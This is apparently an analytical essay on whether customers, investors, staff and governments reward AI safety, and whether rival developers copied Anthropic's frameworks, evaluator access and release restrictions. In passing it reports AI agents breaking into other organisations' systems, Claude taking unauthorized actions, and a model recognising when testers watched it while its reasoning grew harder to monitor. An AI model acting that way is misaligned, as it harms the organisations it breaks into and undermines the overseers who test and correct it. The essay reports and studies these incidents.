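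Delaying a model's release is more expensive. If waiting several months cost a company a tenth of its yearly sales, customers would have to pay about 11% more to make up for it. The evidence might be good enough to detect a premium of 20% or 30%, but it is too crude to rule out one of a few per cent.

### Businesses

Amodei argues that businesses already pay for safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he thinks enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that these qualities are also needed to avoid disaster.

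Anthropic's sales have grown quickly, but a company with no reputation for safety could have grown this way too if it had the best coding model. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in a year.

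Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 corporate technology buyers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. When companies moved to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% additional capabilities. The sampling error is about four points either way, so these reasons are practically tied. Menlo also combined security and safety into one answer, so a company worried about leaking customer records gave the same answer as one worried about weapons. A year later, Menlo estimated that Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models had risen from 24% to 40%. It attributed much of the rise to coding, where it estimated Anthropic's share at 54%.

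The third quarter of 2026 was a rough, unplanned test of whether customers pay for safety. Anthropic still had its reputation for safety, but customers liked its models less, and its quarterly revenue growth fell below 50%. thezvi blames disappointing versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable customers, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. He writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, even though OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July.

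According to data from Ramp, a business payments company, Astra took about 13% of corporate AI spending, against 8% for Fable. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives these figures for individual models, so they leave out Opus and don't show which company sold more overall. But they suggest that many businesses were willing to buy from OpenAI soon after its agents had broken into another company.

About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers, which The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX owns xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card. If SpaceX is one of the two, it probably values Claude mainly for something other than Anthropic's safety work.

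#### What the Vercel figures mean

On Vercel's platform in August, open models handled more than half of the text, so Anthropic's share was below half, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Even if its share of the text was just under half, customers paid nearly twice as much per unit of text for Claude as they paid on average for other models. If its share was a quarter, they paid more than five times as much.

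So Anthropic can charge a large premium, but we can't tell from these figures why customers pay it. Claude may write better code, or developers may have built their software around it and not want to switch. To measure how much buyers pay for safety, we would need to compare what they pay for two models that are equally good at the same job but differ in safety.

The figures also don't show that customers abandoned closed models. Suppose 100 units of text went through Vercel in April, 13 to open models and 87 to closed ones. If total traffic had grown by at least 74% by August, closed models would still have handled at least 87 units, even though their share had fallen to half. Growth like that is plausible in this market, and some of the traffic to open models may have come from new uses that weren't worth Claude's price.

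Vercel mostly serves people who build websites and apps. Hospitals and banks, which probably care more about a supplier's safety record, may behave differently. Still, for more than half of the text on the platform, developers chose models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, as saying OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning rivals could take their customers fairly easily.

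### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts and label the company a "supply chain risk", and that rivals had signed broader agreements.

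Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that night and said the agreement included similar limits. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

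The $200 million contract, spread over two years, was worth $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The label was potentially much more damaging, because it could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work and frighten other customers. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

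Anthropic may well have lost some of that business, but its total revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. City AM put its valuation at about $380 billion in February, and by November it was worth more than $1 trillion. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company filed to go public despite the blacklisting. The risk remained in October, when Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

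The government punished Anthropic for restricting what a customer could do with its models, which is only a small part of safety work. A rival could test its models as thoroughly as Anthropic does and still let the Pentagon use them for anything legal. But the episode reverses the penalty in the pricing example, because the government penalised Anthropic for keeping a safeguard.

#### The rush to download Claude

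Many consumers sided with Anthropic. At the end of January, Claude was just outside the top 100 free iPhone apps in the United States, according to Sensor Tower figures that TechCrunch published. It rose to sixth on Wednesday 25 February, fourth the next day and first on Saturday, ahead of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower also estimated that nearly four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT that Saturday as on the day before.

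The dispute doesn't explain the whole climb. Anthropic had run a Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February that mocked advertising in chatbots, and Claude spent most of that month in the top 20. People who downloaded it at the end of the month may also have disliked government surveillance, the Trump administration or OpenAI's agreement, without caring how thoroughly Anthropic tests its models.

Claude was still at the top of the app rankings in the first week of March. Similarweb estimated that it had about 11 million daily users on phones by then, compared with about 250 million for ChatGPT. App rankings count recent downloads, so a week at the top shows a burst of interest but is weak evidence of how many people stayed or paid. DeepSeek's app had reached first place in January 2025 without a reputation for safety.

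Even so, consumers can bring in business customers. In its prospectus, quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because those who like Claude encourage their employers to buy it. Some of the second-quarter revenue growth may have started with the people who downloaded Claude in protest, though Anthropic was also releasing new models and adding coding customers.

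### The bans on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks of it becoming popular in January 2025. Their stated reasons were mostly about data, so the restrictions are weak evidence that entrants are penalized for skipping safety work.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Restriction | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection regulator | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about how it handled personal data |
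| Taiwan | 31 January | Barred government agencies from using it | Data leaking across borders |
| Texas | 31 January | Banned it from state devices | Chinese apps harvesting data |
| Australia | 4 February | Banned it from government devices | Data collection, and a foreign government's power to demand the data |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | Suspended new downloads until April | Breaches of data protection law |

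In Italy and South Korea, a European or American company that handled data as DeepSeek did could have faced the same action. In Texas, Taiwan and Australia, DeepSeek's nationality was essential to the concern, because Chinese law can require companies to help the state. None of these authorities based its decision mainly on whether the model would help someone make a weapon or would escape its operators' control.

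Most of the restrictions also did not apply to the downloadable model. By the end of January, Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 on their own cloud services. Using it there keeps customers' data away from DeepSeek, which addresses the privacy problem, but does not prevent the model from giving dangerous advice.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Buyers could use those results, but they came months after the first bans.

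Governments sometimes act because of what a model produces. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised changes. The blocks penalised xAI for weak safeguards, but only after the model was on sale and the harm was visible.

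Bans on Chinese models can also help American companies commercially. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American calls to slow down was "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

### Investors

Anthropic told investors that building trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it", Wang and Soni report. In the same prospectus, it said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Both can be true if the market rewards safety only later, or by less than it costs. In thezvi's reading, the company played down how much it would give up for safety, which would be odd if it expected investors to value such sacrifices highly.

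Investors were at least willing to tolerate Anthropic's safety commitments. They bought shares even though the cover of the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic has duties as a public benefit corporation and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. They may have thought safety would make the company more valuable, or only that these arrangements would rarely cost them much.

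Investors also have a defensive reason to care about safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Rolfes describes AI incidents as an operational risk that grows as agents get more freedom and more access to real systems. Such incidents could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation, slower deployments and less trust from business customers. An investor who agrees would pay for safety work that prevents these losses, but not for work that protects only people outside the company.

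#### The day Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%

When Amodei announced the six-week training delay on 30 November, Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports that this added about $190 billion to the company's market value. If the delay had caused that increase, it would be very strong evidence that investors pay for safety.

Investors had several other reasons to buy. Reuters had reported that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treats the rumours as a major cause of the rise. Funds that track MSCI's indexes also needed to buy shares, because Anthropic was joining those indexes at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. One analyst estimated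 that the company's annualized revenue would rise from $81 billion at the end of October to about $89 billion by December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

The shares had also been rising before the announcement. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they gained about 11% on Friday and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. Index buying doesn't guarantee a rise. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

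Other companies' shares rose that Monday too. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German market report, lists gains for three computer security companies: 10.1% for Palo Alto Networks, 11.8% for Cloudflare and 8.3% for CrowdStrike. It calls Amodei's essay the trigger for Anthropic's rise but says there is no way to prove this. Anthropic had been on the market for only seven trading days, and its shares fell 13% between the opening and the close on the first, so a 15.9% move is less remarkable than it would be for a more stable share.

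Even investors who did buy because of the delay might have had reasons unrelated to safety. They might have welcomed a slower schedule because it could reduce Anthropic's spending on short-term computing capacity, which was $5 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. These investors might also have hoped that the law Amodei proposed would slow down Anthropic's rivals.

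A better test would look at many delays announced on days with little other news, and compare each company's share-price change with that of similar companies. At best, the rise on 30 November suggests that a six-week delay does not alarm investors when they have many other reasons to be optimistic.

### Staff

Researchers may be willing to give up more for safety than anyone else, by turning down better offers elsewhere. When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's alignment work in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

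Like the sales figures, these ratios don't isolate the effect of safety. Anthropic was growing fast, and its employees could expect their shares to become much more valuable. SignalFire itself gave much of the credit to a culture that allowed staff a lot of independence.

If its reputation does let Anthropic pay employees less, the saving could be substantial. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If they cost an average of $1 million each and would accept 10% less to work for a company they consider careful, Anthropic would save $530 million a year. That alone would cover about a third of the estimated cost of computing for safety research. The $1 million and 10% figures are invented but fairly plausible.

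A reputation that attracts conscientious people can also be hard to maintain, and people who accept less money for the sake of a mission are more likely to leave if they stop believing in it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He described the safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. City AM reports that another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left earlier in 2026, partly because of changes to the company's safety policy.

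### What buyers can observe

A system card gives buyers some information about a developer's safety work. OpenAI reported that, in one of its own computer-use tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. But Tom's Hardware reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and the model had begun to recognise when testers were watching it. A buyer who sees only the lower percentage could easily overestimate how much safer Astra is.

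Independent ratings are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades developers on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the Chinese company that makes the GLM models) received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

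The experts rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that does good work in private can get a poor grade. The grades also don't help a business much in choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade. Anthropic's numerical score was slightly higher, but a customer is unlikely to pay much more for such a small difference.

Public incidents get more attention than system cards or ratings, but they are an unreliable measure of how careful a company is. KTVU reports that Google's AI break-ins happened in May and that the company disclosed them in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found its own break-ins by reviewing its test runs. A customer who counted incidents would penalise a company for looking carefully for them and favour one that kept poor records.

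Buyers can also learn about precautions late. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic appeared to be continuing its training. At the start of September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Customers could not have rewarded Anthropic for the pause during those weeks because they did not know about it.

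There is little sign that low-rated developers have lost much business because of their ratings. Open models took a rapidly growing share of Vercel's traffic in the months after the index appeared, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. DeepSeek lost some government users, but mostly because of concerns about data and the company's nationality. xAI has never been one of the three leading developers, so its smaller market share could reflect the quality of its models as easily as its D grade. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, but that same month Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would make it available on military networks.

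## Whether rivals copied stricter safety practices

Customers and investors give a rival little reason to copy safety work that protects outsiders. The rival might copy it anyway, to avoid looking careless next to a more careful competitor or to get ahead of a likely law. If Anthropic raises standards in this way, we would expect other developers to adopt its practices after it does, including the expensive parts as well as the wording. Dates and documents show which developer adopted a practice first and how much of it the others adopted later. It is much harder to tell whether a rival would have adopted it without Anthropic's example, because governments, accidents and shared advisers gave all the developers reasons to adopt similar practices.

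### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework by a leading developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy's most demanding commitment was to pause training more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind what the models could do. The table covers only the first version of each framework, because several developers have since rewritten theirs.

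| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | Yes: pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | Yes: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | Partly: put development or release on hold, or take other steps |
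| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16½ months | Yes, but only for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Nearly 17 months | No general duty; may shut a system down in an emergency |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | 22 months | Yes: suspend development or release past a "red line" |

On paper, most of these developers copied substance as well as form. OpenAI's rule was about as strict as Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind's allowed an alternative to stopping. Meta's rule covered only models that would "uniquely" enable an attack, which excludes a model if a competitor's already gives the same help. But a promise to stop does not constrain a company until a model comes close to the threshold, and each company chose its own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

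The Shanghai laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so it does not compete with Claude as DeepSeek or Moonshot does. Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework and missed the deadline. DeepSeek had not published one by the end of 2025.

The dates when rivals published their safety frameworks fit the schedule of government summits at least as well as they fit Anthropic's example. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. OpenAI announced on 26 October that it was writing a framework, and published it about seven weeks later. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before a third summit, which opened in Paris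 on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day it opened. A company following only Anthropic's example would have had no reason to wait for the summit.

Anthropic may still have influenced what the companies had to promise. Under the Seoul commitments, each company was to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. That is close to the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier. But Paul Christiano had developed the idea outside Anthropic, and the evaluators who promoted it already knew several developers. METR's website, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, mentions informal pre-release testing with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so OpenAI could have got the idea from the same people as Anthropic.

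### Anthropic's own assessment

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, it concluded that the race to the top had partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the original. That is a fair description of OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic also pointed out that California, New York and the European Union had started to require such frameworks.

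Anthropic also claims that some companies had introduced filters against biological weapons like its own. Because these filters are costly, copying them is a more significant step than copying a policy document. Anthropic switched on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July, and xAI described biological filters for Grok 4 in August.

In February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its framework at the time required safeguards once a model reached that level, so OpenAI would probably have needed filters that summer whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's published research on filters may have made them cheaper to build, and if Anthropic's policy helped inspire OpenAI's framework, it also influenced OpenAI's decision indirectly.

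Anthropic was more open about what had failed. It had expected to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and developers release more capable models before such studies finish.

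The company also found that governments had moved slowly and that it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It had kept the cost of its safeguards reasonable so far, but did not expect to be able to continue doing so.

Anthropic had an interest in both parts of this assessment, since the successes supported its reason for existing and the failures supported its decision to loosen its policy. Still, the admission about thresholds is damaging, because if the company that wrote the policy can't say whether a model has crossed a threshold, its rivals can easily claim that theirs haven't.

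### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems. Altman replied on X the same day that this was a great idea and "we will do the same", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's essay, but these endorsements did not commit their companies to giving evaluators access.

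Altman's reply is unusually good evidence of imitation, because he said whose promise he was copying. But neither company had said exactly what it was promising. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre who now works at the evaluator Transluce, said that even evaluators were unsure what "embedded" meant, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

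Anthropic moved first. Six days after the promise, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Building a business of that size alongside the company it evaluates may limit Accenture's independence. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, which has no such venture with the company, had started to receive employee-like access.

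In difficult negotiations with evaluators, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open, according to the Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has since created three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs approval to publish.

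On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms in the table for Apollo Research and Transluce come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

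| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
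| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

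METR's work allows the closest comparison because it involves both companies. At OpenAI, METR will study the largest reinforcement learning run so far, including records from the monitors that watch for misbehaviour, and will set its own priorities within that run. This is valuable, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

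Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. His description matches the published terms, though he may have a grievance.

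Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* does, though, list Google DeepMind and Meta, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as close collaborators on METR's study of what models could get away with inside the companies that built them. So OpenAI copied the promise within a day and part of the practice within about nine weeks, while the other three have so far copied neither.

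### Restricted releases after Mythos

Rivals also began to hold back their most capable models. In April, Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use Mythos. A week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, only to vetted users. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month with restricted initial access, according to Business Today.

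The order of events is consistent with imitation, but how quickly OpenAI acted in April suggests another explanation. OpenAI had launched its vetting scheme for cyber users in February, before Mythos was public, and used that scheme for the new model. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed in the highest cyber category of its own framework, which gave the company a reason to restrict access unrelated to Anthropic.

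Mythos may have made these decisions easier. Anthropic's revenue had kept growing fast while it held the model back, so a rival's executives could no longer assume that doing the same would ruin their business. This influence is plausible, but it would leave little trace in public documents.

Z.ai, by contrast, let anyone download GLM-5.3. When a San Francisco company restricts a release, defenders get some extra time, but evidently not every company that catches up does the same.

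### The November proposals to slow down

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans to slow development. OpenAI accepted slower releases, while Anthropic delayed its next training run and asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait.

By late September, OpenAI's representatives had told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to the Associated Press. The two companies may have worked out their similar November proposals together, or found that they wanted the same thing, so these dates are not enough to conclude that either persuaded the other.

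They also had commercial reasons to want it. Hindustan Times argued after Amodei's first essay that none of his proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, because its models were already intelligent enough for most business customers. A slowdown could help the company if it also bound the makers of cheap open models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big developers were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. If he is right, we would expect two market leaders with a common interest to agree, so OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic is little evidence of whether a careful company can change a careless one.

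Google gave no sign of joining them. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he said using AI to improve AI was speeding up the company's development. He thought human oversight would remain essential, but Google had released four new Gemini models in recent months.

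### Which explanation fits the dates

If companies were mainly copying Anthropic, we would expect them to act soon after it did, use similar language and sometimes say they were copying it. Altman's reply in September fits this pattern very well. OpenAI's 2023 framework fits reasonably well, although the Bletchley summit and Christiano's work are good alternative explanations. Meta and xAI took so long to produce their frameworks that they can't have felt much pressure from Anthropic's example.

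A shared deadline should produce a cluster of publications just before it, and the Seoul commitments did. Google DeepMind revised its framework, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, in the same week or so as Meta and xAI. But the deadline can't explain why OpenAI published five months before the summit, and it has little bearing on the promises of 2026.

Laws can be expected to change the behaviour of every company they cover, including reluctant ones, at around the time they take effect. All five large American developers had published at least a draft framework before any law required one. Laws may have had more effect on what they did next. xAI promised to revise its draft within three months but took six, publishing the revision on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after European duties for general-purpose models began. No law required OpenAI to admit evaluators in 2026.

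However, at the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed the voluntary White House accord, which included outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI wrote that its programme supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise. This weakens the case that OpenAI was still following Anthropic by November, but it doesn't rule out Anthropic's influence, because the accord came only 17 days after Amodei's essay and contained a similar request. President Trump had dismissed the essay's concerns the day after it appeared, so either he changed his mind quickly or he saw the accord as an easy way to avoid regulation.

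If incidents were the main cause of stricter practices, the company with the worst one should change first, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI did start early. After the Hugging Face breach, it let three outside researchers investigate on site for a total of six days, and it paused some training in August. California later sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to invite outsiders in even without Anthropic's example. But Google's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems, and neither company has announced embedded evaluators. Their incidents were less notorious, so this is only weak evidence that the breach alone would not have been enough to change OpenAI's practices without Anthropic's example.

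Staff moving between companies could also spread safety practices. If so, the companies that hire most from Anthropic should resemble it most. SignalFire found that engineers were far more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, so staff movement probably does not explain what OpenAI did. It better explains what Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI.

Deadlines and incidents probably explain most of the timing, and Anthropic deserves some credit for what the companies agreed to. Internal documents would settle the question most clearly. If they showed that OpenAI's executives discussed how looking worse than Anthropic could hurt the company when they approved the assessors' terms, Anthropic's supporters would have much stronger evidence than a sequence of dates.

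### Practices that began elsewhere

OpenAI took some safety measures before Anthropic did. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, OpenAI was the careful newcomer, and it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. In March 2023, six months before Anthropic's framework, OpenAI published the results of outside tests of whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, run by the group that later became METR.

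OpenAI also tried on-site evaluation before Amodei proposed it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic had already been moving towards outside review. Its February policy required it in some circumstances, and from April the trust that can elect most of its directors could request an outside review and had to approve the reviewers, according to the company's list of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). The two companies were developing similar ideas at the same time, and Amodei was the first to publicly promise employee-like access.

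Google has taken its own approach. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models independently. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of tests that run in cryptographically secure environments. These tests could make benchmark results easier to trust without placing outsiders inside the company. They could not replace people who read internal records and talk to staff, but companies could find them easier to accept. Google did not need Anthropic's example to start on them.

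## Whether careful developers loosened their promises to match rivals

A safety framework can weaken as it spreads from one company to another, because each developer writes its own exceptions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all adopted a *competitor clause*, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards, or proceed without them, because of what rivals do. These clauses are the clearest written sign that a less careful rival can set the benchmark for its competitors.

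### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The clause in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most precise of the three. In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

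Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to make tests for disinformation voluntary. The case for the clause is strongest for misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, people whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead, so OpenAI's filter prevents few attacks. The case is much weaker for accidents. OpenAI's agents are no safer when a rival's agents break out of their test systems, and if OpenAI became careless too, it would add a second source of such incidents. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause in that situation, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

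OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, so it cannot match a careless one, but it can come close. If protection were scored from 0 to 10 and the rival were at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still comply, as long as it thought the overall risk had barely changed.

Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption may depend on whether similar organisations adopt them. It set no special procedure for determining whether those organisations had done so.

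According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI said it had paused training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI would have trouble proving that a rival was careless unless the rival published its model's weights or had an accident in public.

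OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the competitor clause, and in 2026 its practice became stricter. The monitoring system it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to severe risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023. The rewrite may change or remove the competitor clause.

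### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

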